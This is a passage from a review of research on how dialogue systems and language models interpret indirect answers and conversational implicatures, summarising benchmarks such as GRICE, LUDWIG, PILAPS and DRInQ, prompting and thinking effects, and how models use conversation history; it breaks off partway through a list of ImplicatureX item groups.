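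This definition captures Grice's point that an implicature draws on background knowledge, but it does not specify how a system should find the missing fact. One author recorded what kind of knowledge a listener needed in each of 141 examples. Basic knowledge of the language was enough in 30 percent of cases, while 24 percent required common sense and 14 percent required knowledge of idioms, slang or figures of speech. Most of the rest required knowledge of the speakers' shared history or of the speaker's goals and beliefs.

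Yusupujiang and Ginzburg's collection is small because indirect answers are rare and hard to identify. They labelled 2,040 questions from the British National Corpus and found 35 indirect answers. Adding examples from three other collections brought the total to 458. Four trained annotators then judged 65 of the question-answer pairs independently and agreed about as often as they would by chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.025, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yusupujiang and Ginzburg, both experts, agreed moderately well on another sample. If trained people can't agree on which answers are indirect, a system's accuracy score on this material would mean little. The two also trained DialoGPT, a model for generating replies, on the collection, and only one of its 20 test replies was an indirect answer.

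### Dialogues generated by a grammar

One way to avoid disagreement is to generate the dialogues by computer, so that the correct meaning is known in advance. *GRICE* (Zheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) uses a program that sets up a small world of people, rooms and objects, then produces conversations about it from a grammar. A speaker asked "Did you put the apples in the kitchen?" may reply "I was in the living room", which implies no. Replying "Some are" when asked whether all the apples are in the kitchen implies that not all are. Saying that Jack was in the kitchen or the bedroom implies that the speaker doesn't know which.

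GRICE covers five types of implicature, though one of them, strengthening, is doubtful. For example, someone asks whether some of the apples are in the kitchen and is told "All of them are there," which states the stronger claim outright rather than implying it.

A system first picks the explicit meaning of each answer from four options, then answers questions about the whole conversation, such as where the apples are. The best system on the first task was a memory network, which stores each exchange and looks up the relevant ones. It chose the right meaning 97.3 percent of the time, compared with 98.5 percent for people. On the second task it scored only 67.3 percent, while people scored 97.5 percent.

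Zheng and colleagues suspect that the network had learned the limited range of sentences the grammar can produce but could not use the meanings it recovered. The format may also explain part of the drop, since the second task requires producing a word rather than choosing among four options. But when the researchers added a module that worked out the implied meaning explicitly and passed it on, the score rose to 73.1 percent, above the 71.1 percent of a fine-tuned BERT. This suggests that part of the difficulty was using the implicature in later reasoning.

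### Testing a language model on one LUDWIG item

The classifiers above learned from thousands of labelled pairs. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models could interpret indirect answers without such training. Their test set, LUDWIG, comes from a collection of short exchanges that George and Mamidi (2019) presented in *Conversational implicatures in English dialogue*. They annotated each exchange by hand with what the second speaker implied. In one, a person asks "Did you drink the milk I kept on the table?" and the other replies "The cat seems to be happy."

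Writers produced most of these implicatures, although Ruis and colleagues describe them as naturally occurring and they are more natural than GRICE's. George and Mamidi took about half from listening exercises for the TOEFL English exam, partly because examiners design these to contain implied meanings. They took most of the rest from film scripts and wrote some themselves. Ruis and colleagues kept the 718 exchanges with a clear yes-or-no meaning, using 600 for testing and 118 as solved examples to show the models. Other test sets, including PILAPS, have since reused LUDWIG.

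The test of a single item works as follows:

1. Esther asks whether Juan can come to her party on Friday, and he replies, "I have to work." The correct interpretation is no.
2. The researchers put the exchange into a template, which reports the question and the response and ends with "which means".
3. They complete the template twice, once with "no" and once with "yes".
4. The model assigns a probability to each complete text.
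5. The item counts as correct if the text ending in "no" is the more probable.
6. The researchers repeat this with five other templates, because small changes in wording can affect a model's answer.

If C is everything up to "which means", the probability of the first text is p(C) × p(no|C) and that of the second is p(C) × p(yes|C). Since p(C) appears in both, the comparison depends only on whether the model gives "no" or "yes" the higher probability as the next word. If it gives "no" a probability of 0.03, "yes" 0.02 and "he" 0.40 (invented numbers), the item counts as correct even though the model would have continued with "he".

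Ruis and colleagues defend this leniency by arguing that continuations other than "no", such as "He can't come", would also be right, and that nobody could list them all. OpenAI did not provide the probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the researchers asked these models for a "yes" or "no" and checked which one they gave.

Five people also answered each item in LUDWIG, and their average score was 86.2 percent. Some of the answers marked wrong were for exchanges with more than one reasonable interpretation, and others were for items with annotation errors. A perfect score would therefore require matching some incorrect labels.

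### Which kinds of training helped

Ruis and colleagues compared four groups of models, with and without a few solved examples in the prompt. This table shows some of their results.

| Training | Model | No examples (%) | Five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| Base model | OPT, 13 billion | 61.0 | 67.4 |
| Base model | Cohere, 52 billion | 58.5 | 65.1 |
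| Further training on conversations | BlenderBot, 2.7 billion | 53.4 | 53.3 |
| One instruction for each data set | T0, 11 billion | 55.6 | 47.0 |
| One instruction for each data set | Flan-T5, 11 billion | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| A new instruction for each example | Cohere-command, 52 billion | 60.2 | 75.4 |
| A new instruction for each example | ChatGPT | 72.1 | 73.9 |
| A new instruction for each example | GPT-4 | 81.8 | 82.0 |

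Without examples, the base models did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. BlenderBot, which had further training on conversations, did worse than most of them. This fits the earlier evidence that a system can learn to predict replies without registering what the speaker implied. But BlenderBot was the only conversational model in the comparison and much smaller than the best base models. Its score shows that conversational data were not enough at that size, but it is weak evidence of what such data would add to a larger model.

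Developers instruction-tuned two groups of models. For T0 and Flan-T5, annotators wrote instructions for a whole data set, and the developers reused them for every example in it. For the OpenAI and Cohere-command models, each example had its own instruction, so the instructions were far more varied. Only this second group did clearly better than the base models.

The best evidence that training on instructions caused the improvement comes from two Cohere models. Cohere-command is the 52-billion-parameter base model with this extra training, and it scored ten points higher than the base model when both were given five examples. The OpenAI results are harder to interpret because the company did not publish its methods, and its models may differ in many other ways. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the variety of training tasks matters, but they did not test this separately. Researchers also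 disagree about whether base models lack the ability or just fail to show it in this format.

The format of the prompt affects the score. Cohere-command's score rose from 60.2 to 72.8 percent with one solved example in the prompt, which is unlikely to have taught it what implicatures are. The score did not fall when Ruis and colleagues repeated the test with randomly assigned labels on the examples. The examples apparently showed the model that it should answer "yes" or "no", so its score without them understated its ability.

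Ruis and colleagues also sorted 217 of the test items by type. For people and for most models, answers whose meaning depended on the situation were harder than answers whose meaning came from the words themselves. Understanding "I've gotta get up early" as a reply to "Want to stay for a nightcap?" requires knowing that people who have to get up early tend to avoid drinking late. Understanding "Some" as a reply to "You know all these people?" requires much less background knowledge. GPT-4 outperformed Cohere-command mainly on the easier type, and the two models did about equally well on the situation-dependent items.

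### Asking for the reasoning first

Ruis and colleagues then used chain-of-thought prompting, with five solved examples that included written reasoning. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 82.0 to 86.5 percent, matching the average person's. ChatGPT gained about three points, while the older text-davinci-001 lost seven.

In one item that models persistently got wrong, a person asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it." The implied answer is yes, but the bus may not come. GPT-4 got this wrong with all six templates when it answered immediately, probably because the reply sounds negative. When it reasoned in writing first, it wrote that the speaker must be implying that a bus exists, and it answered correctly with five of the six.

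Kim, Taylor and Kang (2023), in *"Is the Pope Catholic?" Applying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning to Understanding Conversational Implicatures*, prompted a model to reason along the lines of Grice's argument. In one worked example in the prompt, Esther invites Juan to a party and he says that he has to work late. His words do not literally answer her question, but she has no reason to think he has stopped cooperating. He must therefore expect her to supply some background knowledge, here that work usually takes priority over parties. The implied answer is no, and a second worked example leads to a yes.

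With this prompt, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 87 percent on LUDWIG, compared with 71 percent with ordinary solved examples and 63 percent with none. On 492 similar items from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, the corresponding scores were 91, 77 and 68 percent. Many of the model's explanations supplied a plausible missing fact. When the question was "Can he walk now?" and the answer was "He is as strong as an ox", it wrote that exceptional strength suggests being able to walk.

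Kim, Taylor and Kang take this as support for Grice's claim that a hearer can work out an implicature step by step. Spelling out the steps did help the model, but the results don't show that the maxims themselves helped, because there was no comparison with reasoning that left them out. Ruis and colleagues got 83.6 percent from the same model with their own worked reasoning. Even with no examples, text-davinci-003 scored 71 percent when Ruis and colleagues compared probabilities and 63 percent when Kim, Taylor and Kang had it write the answer. Differences of a few points between studies are therefore weak evidence about which prompt is better.

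### Newer models

The models in these studies date from 2023 or earlier, and GPT-4 had already reached the human average on LUDWIG, with a score of 86.5 percent. Since some of the remaining items are ambiguous or mislabelled, the test can do little to distinguish stronger models.

Current models often write out their reasoning before answering without being asked, which developers call thinking. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that thinking raised accuracy on the LUDWIG test set regardless of how many solved examples the prompt contained. The effect on another test set, ImplicatureX, was mixed. With thinking, recognition of implicatures such as "not all" from "some" fell from 100 to 65.2 percent, while recognition that a speaker had cancelled the implicature rose from 46.4 to 94.2 percent. Without thinking, the tested system seems to have drawn the usual inference almost regardless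 of what followed, whereas with thinking it more often took "some" literally. In contrast, thinking moved Claude Opus 4.8 slightly towards the implied reading.

*Entertain, then Cancel* also quotes results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from the original ImplicatureX study by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues (2026). On naturally occurring conversational implicatures, Qwen3-8B scored 42 percent without thinking and 38 percent with a short thinking budget. A high score on LUDWIG does not guarantee a high score on every collection of implicatures, at least for small models.

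*Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (Eo and Lim, 2026) compares spoken indirect answers with replies that contain no words. Each test question offers five interpretations. In the spoken version, a person who asks for help moving house hears "Oh, my legs hurt." In the non-verbal version, the reply is silence (written as three dots), an emoji or a described gesture, such as pointing to a broken laptop after being told to write ten pages a day.

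Most of the 15 models, which date from 2024 and 2025, did well on the spoken replies. An open Llama model with only 3 billion parameters and OpenAI's o3 each chose the right interpretation 96 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for people. The test was probably small, since every model's score is a multiple of two percentage points, as it would be with 50 questions. Even so, the results suggest that models of that period no longer had much trouble with ordinary indirect refusals when the right interpretation was among the options.

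People scored 91 percent on the non-verbal replies. The best model, Qwen with 72 billion parameters, scored 76 percent, o3 scored 73, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 54 and the small Llama model 37. Silence was the hardest reply to interpret, and the models averaged 45 percent on it. In more than half of the errors, the model chose a vague description that was accurate but left out what the silence meant, such as that one person is asking a question and the other is not responding.

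The prompt asked for the underlying intent and told the models to assume that both people were taking part in good faith. All four models that Eo and Lim retested without that assumption did worse. Solved examples helped the larger models, especially o3, but asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 30 points, often because the model settled on a literal interpretation. Eo and Lim did not test models from 2026, so the size of the gap today is unknown. They also presented every gesture and expression as text, which removes much of what a person would see.

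### What a yes-or-no test leaves out

Indirect answers often convey more than a yes or a no. In an example from Ruis and colleagues, someone asks "Can I use your stapler?" and is told "Here's the key to my office." The reply implies that the answer is yes, that the stapler is in the office and that the office is locked. A model that labels the reply "yes" is scored as correct even if it has not inferred that the stapler is in the office. Louis and colleagues similarly note that "Let's go for Italian", as a reply to a dinner invitation, both accepts and states a preference about the food.

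A system can also get the label right from a clue in the wording. Ruis and colleagues looked for such clues in LUDWIG and found no sign that models could rely on them, but most of Circa's labels could be predicted from the answers alone. A careful test therefore has to report how well a system does without the question. A stricter test keeps the answer and changes the question, as with "I'd rather just go to bed". In George and Mamidi's example, "I've cleared the table" means one thing after "Am I in time for supper?" and another after "Have you cleared the table and washed the dishes?".

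LUDWIG also leaves out answers that mean neither yes nor no, so the model only has to choose between the two, and one is always correct. In the film scripts that Wang and colleagues labelled, more than half of the indirect answers were neither. A dialogue system that had learned only to choose between yes and no would interpret an evasive answer as one or the other, and could book a table for someone who had avoided the question.

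The words "which means" in the prompt signal that there is something to interpret, which is missing when a user writes "I have to work" in the middle of a conversation.

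## Errors in reading a speaker's intent from the situation

A listener can read too little or too much into a remark. Suppose a timid guest asks a host who is sitting by an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" A host who replies "No, I'm fine" has taken the words literally and missed a request to close the window. A host who hears an accusation of cruelty has read in more than the situation supports. A dialogue system can make the same errors, and so ignore what a user wants or act on something the user never meant.

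Yes-or-no tests such as LUDWIG cannot separate the two errors, because a wrong answer shows only that the model picked the other word. Researchers have since written multiple-choice tests in which the wrong options match particular kinds of misreading. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026), a study of indirect requests whose meaning depends on a picture, reports both errors, which it calls under-interpretation and over-interpretation. Models made more mistakes when the wording gave fewer hints and they had to rely on the picture.

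### Taking the words literally

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. In each language, 165 items are short stories that researchers wrote for the purpose, covering irony, metaphor, indirect requests and jokes, among other things. Another 718 are indirect answers from LUDWIG, which the team adapted into Chinese. The other 60 come from sitcoms, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese, and cover jokes, irony and flouted maxims. To make the sitcom scenes harder for models to recognise, Cao and colleagues condensed them and changed the characters' names, but left the dialogue unchanged.

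In one multiple-choice item from a sitcom, Mark tells Tom that he is ready to go home. Tom protests that he has only just arrived, and Mark replies, "Good, perfect timing." Mark means that Tom can now take him home. A model can wrongly choose the literal option (Mark is pleased by the coincidence), a hidden meaning that isn't there (Tom should have come earlier to make the most of the evening), or an option that only repeats details of the scene (Mark is congratulating Tom on arriving in time).

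On the three types of item that both sets contain, every model averaged lower on the sitcom dialogue than on the written stories. The eight models' average accuracy fell from 65 to 50 percent in English and from 61 to 48 percent in Chinese. Ten native speakers of each language also answered the sitcom items. The table gives their accuracy and that of the four largest open or commercial models, in percent.

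| | English jokes | English irony | English maxims | Chinese jokes | Chinese irony | Chinese maxims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66.0 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 66.5 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78.3 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.7 | 85.0 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 41.7 | 85.0 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.7 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 23.3 |

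Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash beat the native speakers on five of the six tasks and scored within a point of them on the sixth. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched or beat them on two tasks. The other six models, including four smaller ones that the table omits, scored below the native speakers on every task.

The human baseline is rough because it comes from ten students per language, and Cao and colleagues left it out of their statistical tests. Gemini's largest leads were on jokes, where the right answer is the original punchline. Transcripts of *The Big Bang Theory* are easy to find online, so Gemini may have memorized some punchlines rather than inferred them.

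The literal option was the most common mistake in nearly every comparison. On the written stories it made up 79 percent of the models' errors in English and 66 percent in Chinese. On the sitcom items, people made literal errors too, but less often:

| Sitcom items | Literal share of models' errors (%) | Literal share of people's errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English jokes | 37.5 | 20.6 |
| English irony | 54.3 | 44.8 |
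| English maxims | 65.2 | 59.5 |
| Chinese jokes | 29.6 | 11.9 |
| Chinese irony | 75.6 | 15.0 |
| Chinese maxims | 35.9 | 16.7 |

For English irony and flouted maxims, literal readings make up fairly similar shares of the models' errors and people's errors. The gap is much wider in Chinese, but the native speakers there gave only 20 wrong answers on irony and 18 on maxims, so a few different choices would change their shares a lot. However, shares of errors understate the difference between models and people, because models made more errors. On English maxims, models chose the literal option in about 31 percent of all their answers, and people did so in 12.5 percent.

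Cao and colleagues suggest that models tend to choose literal options because these share many words with the remark, much as models that select replies tended to choose a line copied from the conversation.

A model's origin also seems to matter. Across all tasks, the four models from Chinese developers averaged 67 percent in English and 71 percent in Chinese, while Gemini and the three Llama models averaged 66 percent in English and only 56 percent in Chinese. The language of the training data seems the most likely explanation, but the study covers too few model families to confirm it.

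An earlier paper, *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (Yue, Song and colleagues, 2024), tested models on 200 dialogues from the same Chinese sitcom, *My Own Swordsman*, with four interpretations of one line in each. GPT-4 chose the right one 94 percent of the time, about the same as the 93.1 percent scored by ten people on a sample of 32 items. Six of the other seven models scored between 24 and 57 percent. The questions differ from those in PILAPS, so GPT-4's score does not mean that models have since got worse.

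The remaining model, the open CausalLM, scored 78.5 percent, well above GPT-3.5's 55 percent. Yue and colleagues then had models explain the implied meaning in their own words, and 15 linguistics students rated how reasonable the explanations were. GPT-4 averaged 4.24, GPT-3.5 3.17 and CausalLM 2.33. CausalLM was evidently much better at choosing a good interpretation than at writing one.

### Prompts and thinking time

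Cao and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting and a prompt based on theory of mind, the ability to work out other people's mental states. The theory-of-mind prompt asked what the speaker was thinking, feeling or trying to do.

Neither step-by-step reasoning nor the theory-of-mind prompt helped in every case. The theory-of-mind prompt raised Llama-3.3-70B's average from 67 to 71 percent in English and from 54 to 61 percent in Chinese, but it lowered Gemini's by one to two points in each language. Step-by-step reasoning helped most with LUDWIG's short indirect answers, where the models gained 4.5 points on average, and the theory-of-mind prompt helped most with the sitcom scenes, with a gain of 4.6 points.

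The two prompts had opposite effects on the share of errors that were literal. On the English stories, that share rose from 79 to 80 percent with step-by-step reasoning and fell to 73 percent with the theory-of-mind prompt. The directions were the same for the Chinese stories and for the sitcom items in both languages, although some of the changes were under a point. The theory-of-mind prompt raised accuracy on the English stories by less than three points, so it did more to steer models away from literal readings than to help them find the intended meaning.

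PILAPS tested models with their built-in thinking switched off or minimised. Thinking can itself produce literal readings. *Entertain, then Cancel* found that it made 30 of 40 open models clearly more literal about "some", "or" or both. Moving GPT-5 from its lowest to its highest thinking setting cut the share of "not all" readings of "some" by about 21 percentage points. When a user reports that some of the tests failed, an assistant that thinks more is therefore more likely to allow that all of them did.

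Thinking instead helped with inferences that depend on the situation. The small open model Qwen3-8B gained 10.7 points on figures of speech and 17.5 points on Circa's indirect answers. Thinking also did not make every model read "some" more literally. DeepSeek-V4 moved towards reading it as "not all". Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same when it had to answer yes or no, but moved slightly towards the literal reading when it had three options. Taking "some" literally is not strictly a mistake, so these results show a change in how models interpret people more than a loss of ability.

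### Reading in more than the situation supports

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tests for excessive readings by keeping a question fixed and changing the situation around it. When a stern father asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a video game, he is telling her to stop and do it. When a panicked student asks her classmates the same question, she is admitting that she hasn't finished hers. When a teaching assistant asks it after noticing that they posted the wrong assignment, they mean that they didn't want anyone to do that homework. Because the wording never changes, a model can't learn the answer from the question alone, whereas the Circa classifiers could often learn it from the reply alone.

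The example of the guest and the draughty window comes from one of these items. The model must choose among five things the guest might mean: a request to close the window, advice to put on a jacket, an offer to turn on the heater, a reproach for cruelty, or a sincere question. Each wrong option would fit the same question in some other situation.

Arai and Ren chose 30 everyday questions, had GPT-4o expand them to 300, and paired each question with purposes such as scolding, offering or apologising. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote situations in which a speaker would use the question for that purpose, along with a sentence stating the implied comment. Arai and Ren then showed the items to 62 people and kept the 819 on which at least four out of five chose the same option. They count that option as correct, even if it differs from the meaning GPT-4o wrote the item to convey.

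The test used 400 hard items chosen from a set of 819. People scored 0.88 on average, where guessing would give 0.20. OpenAI's o3 did best of the 12 models with 0.67, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.65. GPT-5 and GPT-4o both scored 0.62, and the small GPT-5 Nano scored 0.45. Asking for a written explanation before the answer made little difference to most models. These figures come from the paper's results table, but its introduction lists GPT-4o as the best model with 76 percent, which does not match any entry in the table.

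### Ill will and telling details

One of two recurring errors that Arai and Ren describe is attributing ill will without good evidence. In one example, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but the model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself," apparently because it interpreted the confident tone as condescending.

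The other error is to give one detail too much weight. A parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People thought the parent wanted the volume down and was just embarrassed to be making another request. The model chose the interpretation that the parent was apologizing for not considering the child's love of music. The word "sheepish" allows that reading, but a listener would have to assume much more to reach it.

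### How much the gap means

The 21-point gap between people and o3 is hard to interpret. Arai and Ren chose the hard items partly because models and people had disagreed on them, which lowers the models' scores. On the full set, GPT-4o reached 82 percent.

Filtering items for human agreement raises the human score. If an item stays in the set only when at least four of five people agree on it, those people will average at least 0.80. The baseline of 0.88 seems to come from the same annotators, so we probably can't infer much from it about how well a new group of people would do.

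The most awkward problem is that GPT-4o wrote the situations. The comment each one was written to suggest matched people's choice on 94 percent of the easier items but only 27 percent of the hard ones. On most of the hard items, then, a model that correctly identifies the intended comment gets no credit, because people took the situation to convey something else. Some of the readings counted as excessive may be the ones the situations were written to suggest.

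The disagreement is still informative, because a dialogue system talks to people and needs to draw the conclusions they would draw. It shows that models sometimes give a word such as "sheepish" more weight than people do. But the scores don't measure how often this happens in ordinary conversation, where users write their own remarks and nobody has selected them for difficulty.

A comparison of human and model writing supports this. Sixteen people wrote situations and implied comments for 64 pairs of question and purpose, and other people rated these alongside GPT-4o's. In one pair, the question "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" was meant as an insult. A human writer had a husband ask it after his wife's home-cooked meal failed. GPT-4o had an adult child ask it "mockingly" on seeing a parent's messy dining area, with the implied comment "This place is a mess; you can't manage the house."

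Raters found GPT-4o's situations more novel in 37 percent of cases and the human-written ones more novel in 22 percent, with no clear preference in the rest. But they were more likely to infer the intended comment from the human-written situations. GPT-4o's situations relied on readers inferring more than they did, much as models infer too much when they read.

### Prompts that discourage over-reading

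Arai and Ren tested prompts aimed at these errors. One told the model not to assume malice that the context does not support. Another told it not to draw an implication from a detail unless the detail clearly bears on why the speaker is asking. The most helpful prompt had the model work out the question's literal meaning, consider how the situation changes that meaning, and only then choose.

On the full set of items, such prompts raised GPT-5 Nano's score from 41 to 73 percent and GPT-5 Mini's from 71 to 81 percent. Larger models' scores hardly changed, and every model stayed below the human average. Nano's starting score is odd because it is lower than the 45 percent it scored on the hard items alone. The original prompt may have suited Nano badly, in which case some of its 32-point gain came from clearer instructions rather than better judgement about speakers.

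### Evidence that models are too charitable

A newer study, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026), complicates the finding about ill will. Five models read a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services the colleague never provided, and then rated the doctor's motives. In most versions, the doctor reports the fraud. The models were Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model, and four Claude models from autumn 2026, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When the doctor reported the fraud, all five rated self-interest and the wish to harm the colleague lower than people did.

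For a similar story, Wu and Shi compared explanations that people and Gemma wrote in their own words. People named a wish to harm or get back at the colleagues in 8.5 to 16.3 percent of their answers, depending on the version, while Gemma did so in at most 1 percent. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's share rose to between 55 and 93 percent. Measurements of Gemma's internal activity showed no sign that it had inferred such a motive without stating it.

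Newer models don't fully explain the difference from DRInQ, because GPT-4o, which Arai and Ren also tested, showed the same charitable pattern in Wu and Shi's earlier data. A more likely explanation is that models rely heavily on what the text states explicitly. If nothing suggests malice, they assume good intentions, and if the text mentions a grudge, they readily name it. DRInQ's situations often contain a loaded word such as "confidently", and the options can include a hostile reading that matches it. This is only a guess, since Wu and Shi studied motives for an action, not the meaning of a remark.

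### Putting a theory of implicature in the prompt

Kim, Taylor and Kang left open whether the maxims themselves had helped in their Gricean prompt. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) came closer to an answer in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*. They gave six models 520 multiple-choice items on irony, metaphor, indirect requests, polite deceit and flouted maxims, with no solved examples. Some prompts summarised Grice's cooperative principle and maxims, and others summarised relevance theory, a later account by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson in which a listener weighs what an interpretation would tell them against the effort of reaching it.

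GPT-4o scored 84.2 percent when it answered immediately, 87.7 percent when it reasoned step by step, 94.0 percent with the summary of Grice and 93.5 percent with the summary of relevance theory. All six models scored between 3 and 10 points higher with the Gricean summary than with either ordinary prompt. Most of GPT-4o's improvement came on irony, where it rose from 69 percent with an immediate answer to 92 percent with the Gricean summary, and on flouted maxims, where it rose from 76 to 89 percent. But on polite deceit, the small model Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77 to 66 percent with the summary.

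Sato and colleagues then tested whether irrelevant theories would also work. GPT-4o scored 81 to 84 percent when told to think in line with graph theory, computational complexity or a theory of sentence structure, which was lower than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. They also invented a "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory", according to which anything said within 50 centimetres of the listener is a command. GPT-4o scored 86.9 percent when given a description of this theory and 90.0 percent when given only its name, almost the same as the 90.2 percent it scored with only the name of Grice's theory.

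For GPT-4o, then, much of the benefit probably comes from a hint that the task is about what speakers mean, and the word "pragmatic" in a made-up name is enough of a hint. A full description of Grice's theory adds about four points. None of the six models dates from 2026, and Gemini-3.5-Flash scored slightly lower with both PILAPS reasoning prompts, which suggests that the strongest recent models may have little to gain from such help.

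The theory prompts may also lead models to find hidden meanings in ordinary remarks, an error this test could not detect. The right answer in all five kinds of item is a nonliteral reading, so a prompt that makes a model quicker to look for hidden meanings can raise its score even if it also causes this error. Sato and colleagues did not include any ordinary remarks, such as a question about the cold from someone who simply wants to know.

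## Keeping track of implied meaning over several turns

An implicature can still matter several turns after the remark that conveyed it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a restaurant table for six at eight o'clock on Friday. The assistant asks whether everyone can make it, and the user replies, "Sam has to work on Friday." This implies that Sam is not coming, so the table should be for five. The user then asks whether the restaurant serves vegetarian food, and after the assistant answers, adds, "Sam finishes at six, by the way." The earlier remark is still true, but the user has cancelled its implicature, because Sam's job no longer keeps him from an eight o'clock dinner. The table should probably be for six after all.

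The user never says outright whether Sam is coming. To book the right table, the assistant has to infer that he isn't, still take this into account after the question about food, and connect the last remark with one several turns earlier. People rely on listeners to do this without comment. In one computer-generated dialogue in GRICE, by Zheng and colleagues, Alice asks Bob whether he saw the apples, and he answers that there is a basket in the dining room. Two questions later she asks, "Did you put them there?" The word "there" refers to a place where Bob had only implied the apples were.

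### How earlier turns reach the reply

The simplest sequence-to-sequence systems keep only one internal state of fixed size for the whole conversation. In the restaurant conversation, each word about vegetarian food may overwrite what the network stored about Sam. *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models* (Serban, Sordoni and colleagues, 2015) instead uses three recurrent networks in a hierarchy. An encoder reads each utterance and turns it into a list of numbers. A context network reads these lists in order and updates its state once per utterance. A decoder then writes the reply from that state.

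With this design, the remark about Sam is only a few updates back instead of several dozen. Serban and colleagues also expected the context network to represent "a form of common ground", such as the topics the speakers share. But they trained the system only to predict the wording of dialogue, and their film conversations were three utterances long, so the network never had to retain more than two earlier utterances.

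Current language models are transformers, a type of network that uses a mechanism called attention. When a transformer predicts the next word, attention lets it draw directly on any earlier word in its input and give some words more weight than others, rather than compressing the conversation into one state. Chat software joins all the messages so far into one text, with markers that show whose turn each one is. The model continues that text, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains.

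The user's exact words about Sam are therefore still available when the assistant makes the booking. But the text contains what people said, not what they implied, so the model has to infer again that Sam is not coming unless an earlier reply stated it. The text also includes the model's own replies, so if the assistant answered the remark about Sam with "Great, six it is", that mistake becomes part of the input for everything it writes later.

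### What happened when researchers scrambled the history

A model can have the earlier turns in its input and still make little use of them. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) tested how much models use the history by training three small models on ordinary conversations and then damaging the history at test time. The models were a transformer and two recurrent networks, one with attention and one without. The ten kinds of damage included shuffling or reversing the utterances, dropping some of them, shuffling the words within each utterance, and deleting all the nouns or all the verbs.

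They measured how much each change raised the model's perplexity on the real next reply. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word. A perplexity of 30 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 30 words, so lower is better. This table shows some results for DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations.

| Change to the history | Recurrent | Recurrent with attention | Transformer |
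|---|---|---|---|
| None (perplexity) | 32.90 | 29.65 | 28.73 |
| Keep only the last utterance | +1.70 | +4.76 | +3.28 |
| Drop the last utterance | +5.08 | +4.84 | +2.43 |
| Drop the first utterance | +0.13 | +0.32 | +0.27 |
| Reverse the order of utterances | +4.04 | +3.31 | +1.25 |
| Shuffle the words in every utterance | +3.37 | +2.82 | +0.15 |
| Delete all nouns | +1.06 | +2.22 | +2.60 |

Most of the changes were small, and the transformer hardly reacted to shuffled words. The recurrent models depended more on order, sometimes heavily. On a set of artificial restaurant bookings, shuffling the utterances raised the plain recurrent model's perplexity by more than 43, from 1.28, while the transformer's rose by only 0.38. In a clothes-shop example, a recurrent model with attention wrote "How much is it?" whether or not the words of the preceding conversation were in order.

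Sankar and colleagues reason that a model makes minimal use of information if destroying it barely affects the predictions. This matters for implicature because word order can change what a speaker implies. "I'd like to go, but I'm tired" declines an invitation, while "I'm tired, but I'd like to go" leans towards accepting it. A model that ignored word order could not tell these sentences apart, because they contain the same words.

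A small average change in perplexity does not prove that a model always ignores the conversation history. Suppose that only 2 percent of the words in the replies depend on something earlier in the conversation, and that damaging the history makes each of those words ten times less probable. The transformer's perplexity would rise only from 28.73 to about 30.1, even though the damage ruined the replies that needed the history. A large rise does not prove understanding either, because scrambled text is unlike anything the model saw in training and may disrupt it for that reason alone.

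The history may also be unnecessary. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied real conversations between people and chatbots and found that 36.4 percent of users' follow-up messages made sense on their own. GPT-5, used as a judge, often rated current models' replies about as good when the models saw only the latest exchange as when they saw the full conversation, although deleting all the history made replies substantially worse. Sankar and colleagues had no comparable measure of how much history a person would need to predict the replies in their data.

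Their results are weak evidence about today's models because the transformer had only two layers, as a larger one overfitted the training data. *Learning from Perturbations* (2021) later applied the same idea to training, using damaged histories to make replies depend more on the real history.

### When a later remark withdraws an implicature

Damaging the history shows whether a model reacts to it, but not whether the model interprets it correctly. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested this directly with ImplicatureX, a set of 271 implicatures, each paired with a remark that cancels it. There are four groups:

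- **"Some, not all" (46 items).** These come from recorded telephone conversations. One speaker says that some places "really nail them for tax", then adds, "I think they all do that now."
- **News articles (31 items).** An article reports that growers have developed Fuji apples to age as well as Granny apples, which implies that they last as long. A further sentence then casts doubt on the experiments.
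- **Written exchanges (144 items).** The researchers took these from existing tests, including Circa. Someone who offers help hears "I think C was looking for someone to do X", and then that C must have finished by now.
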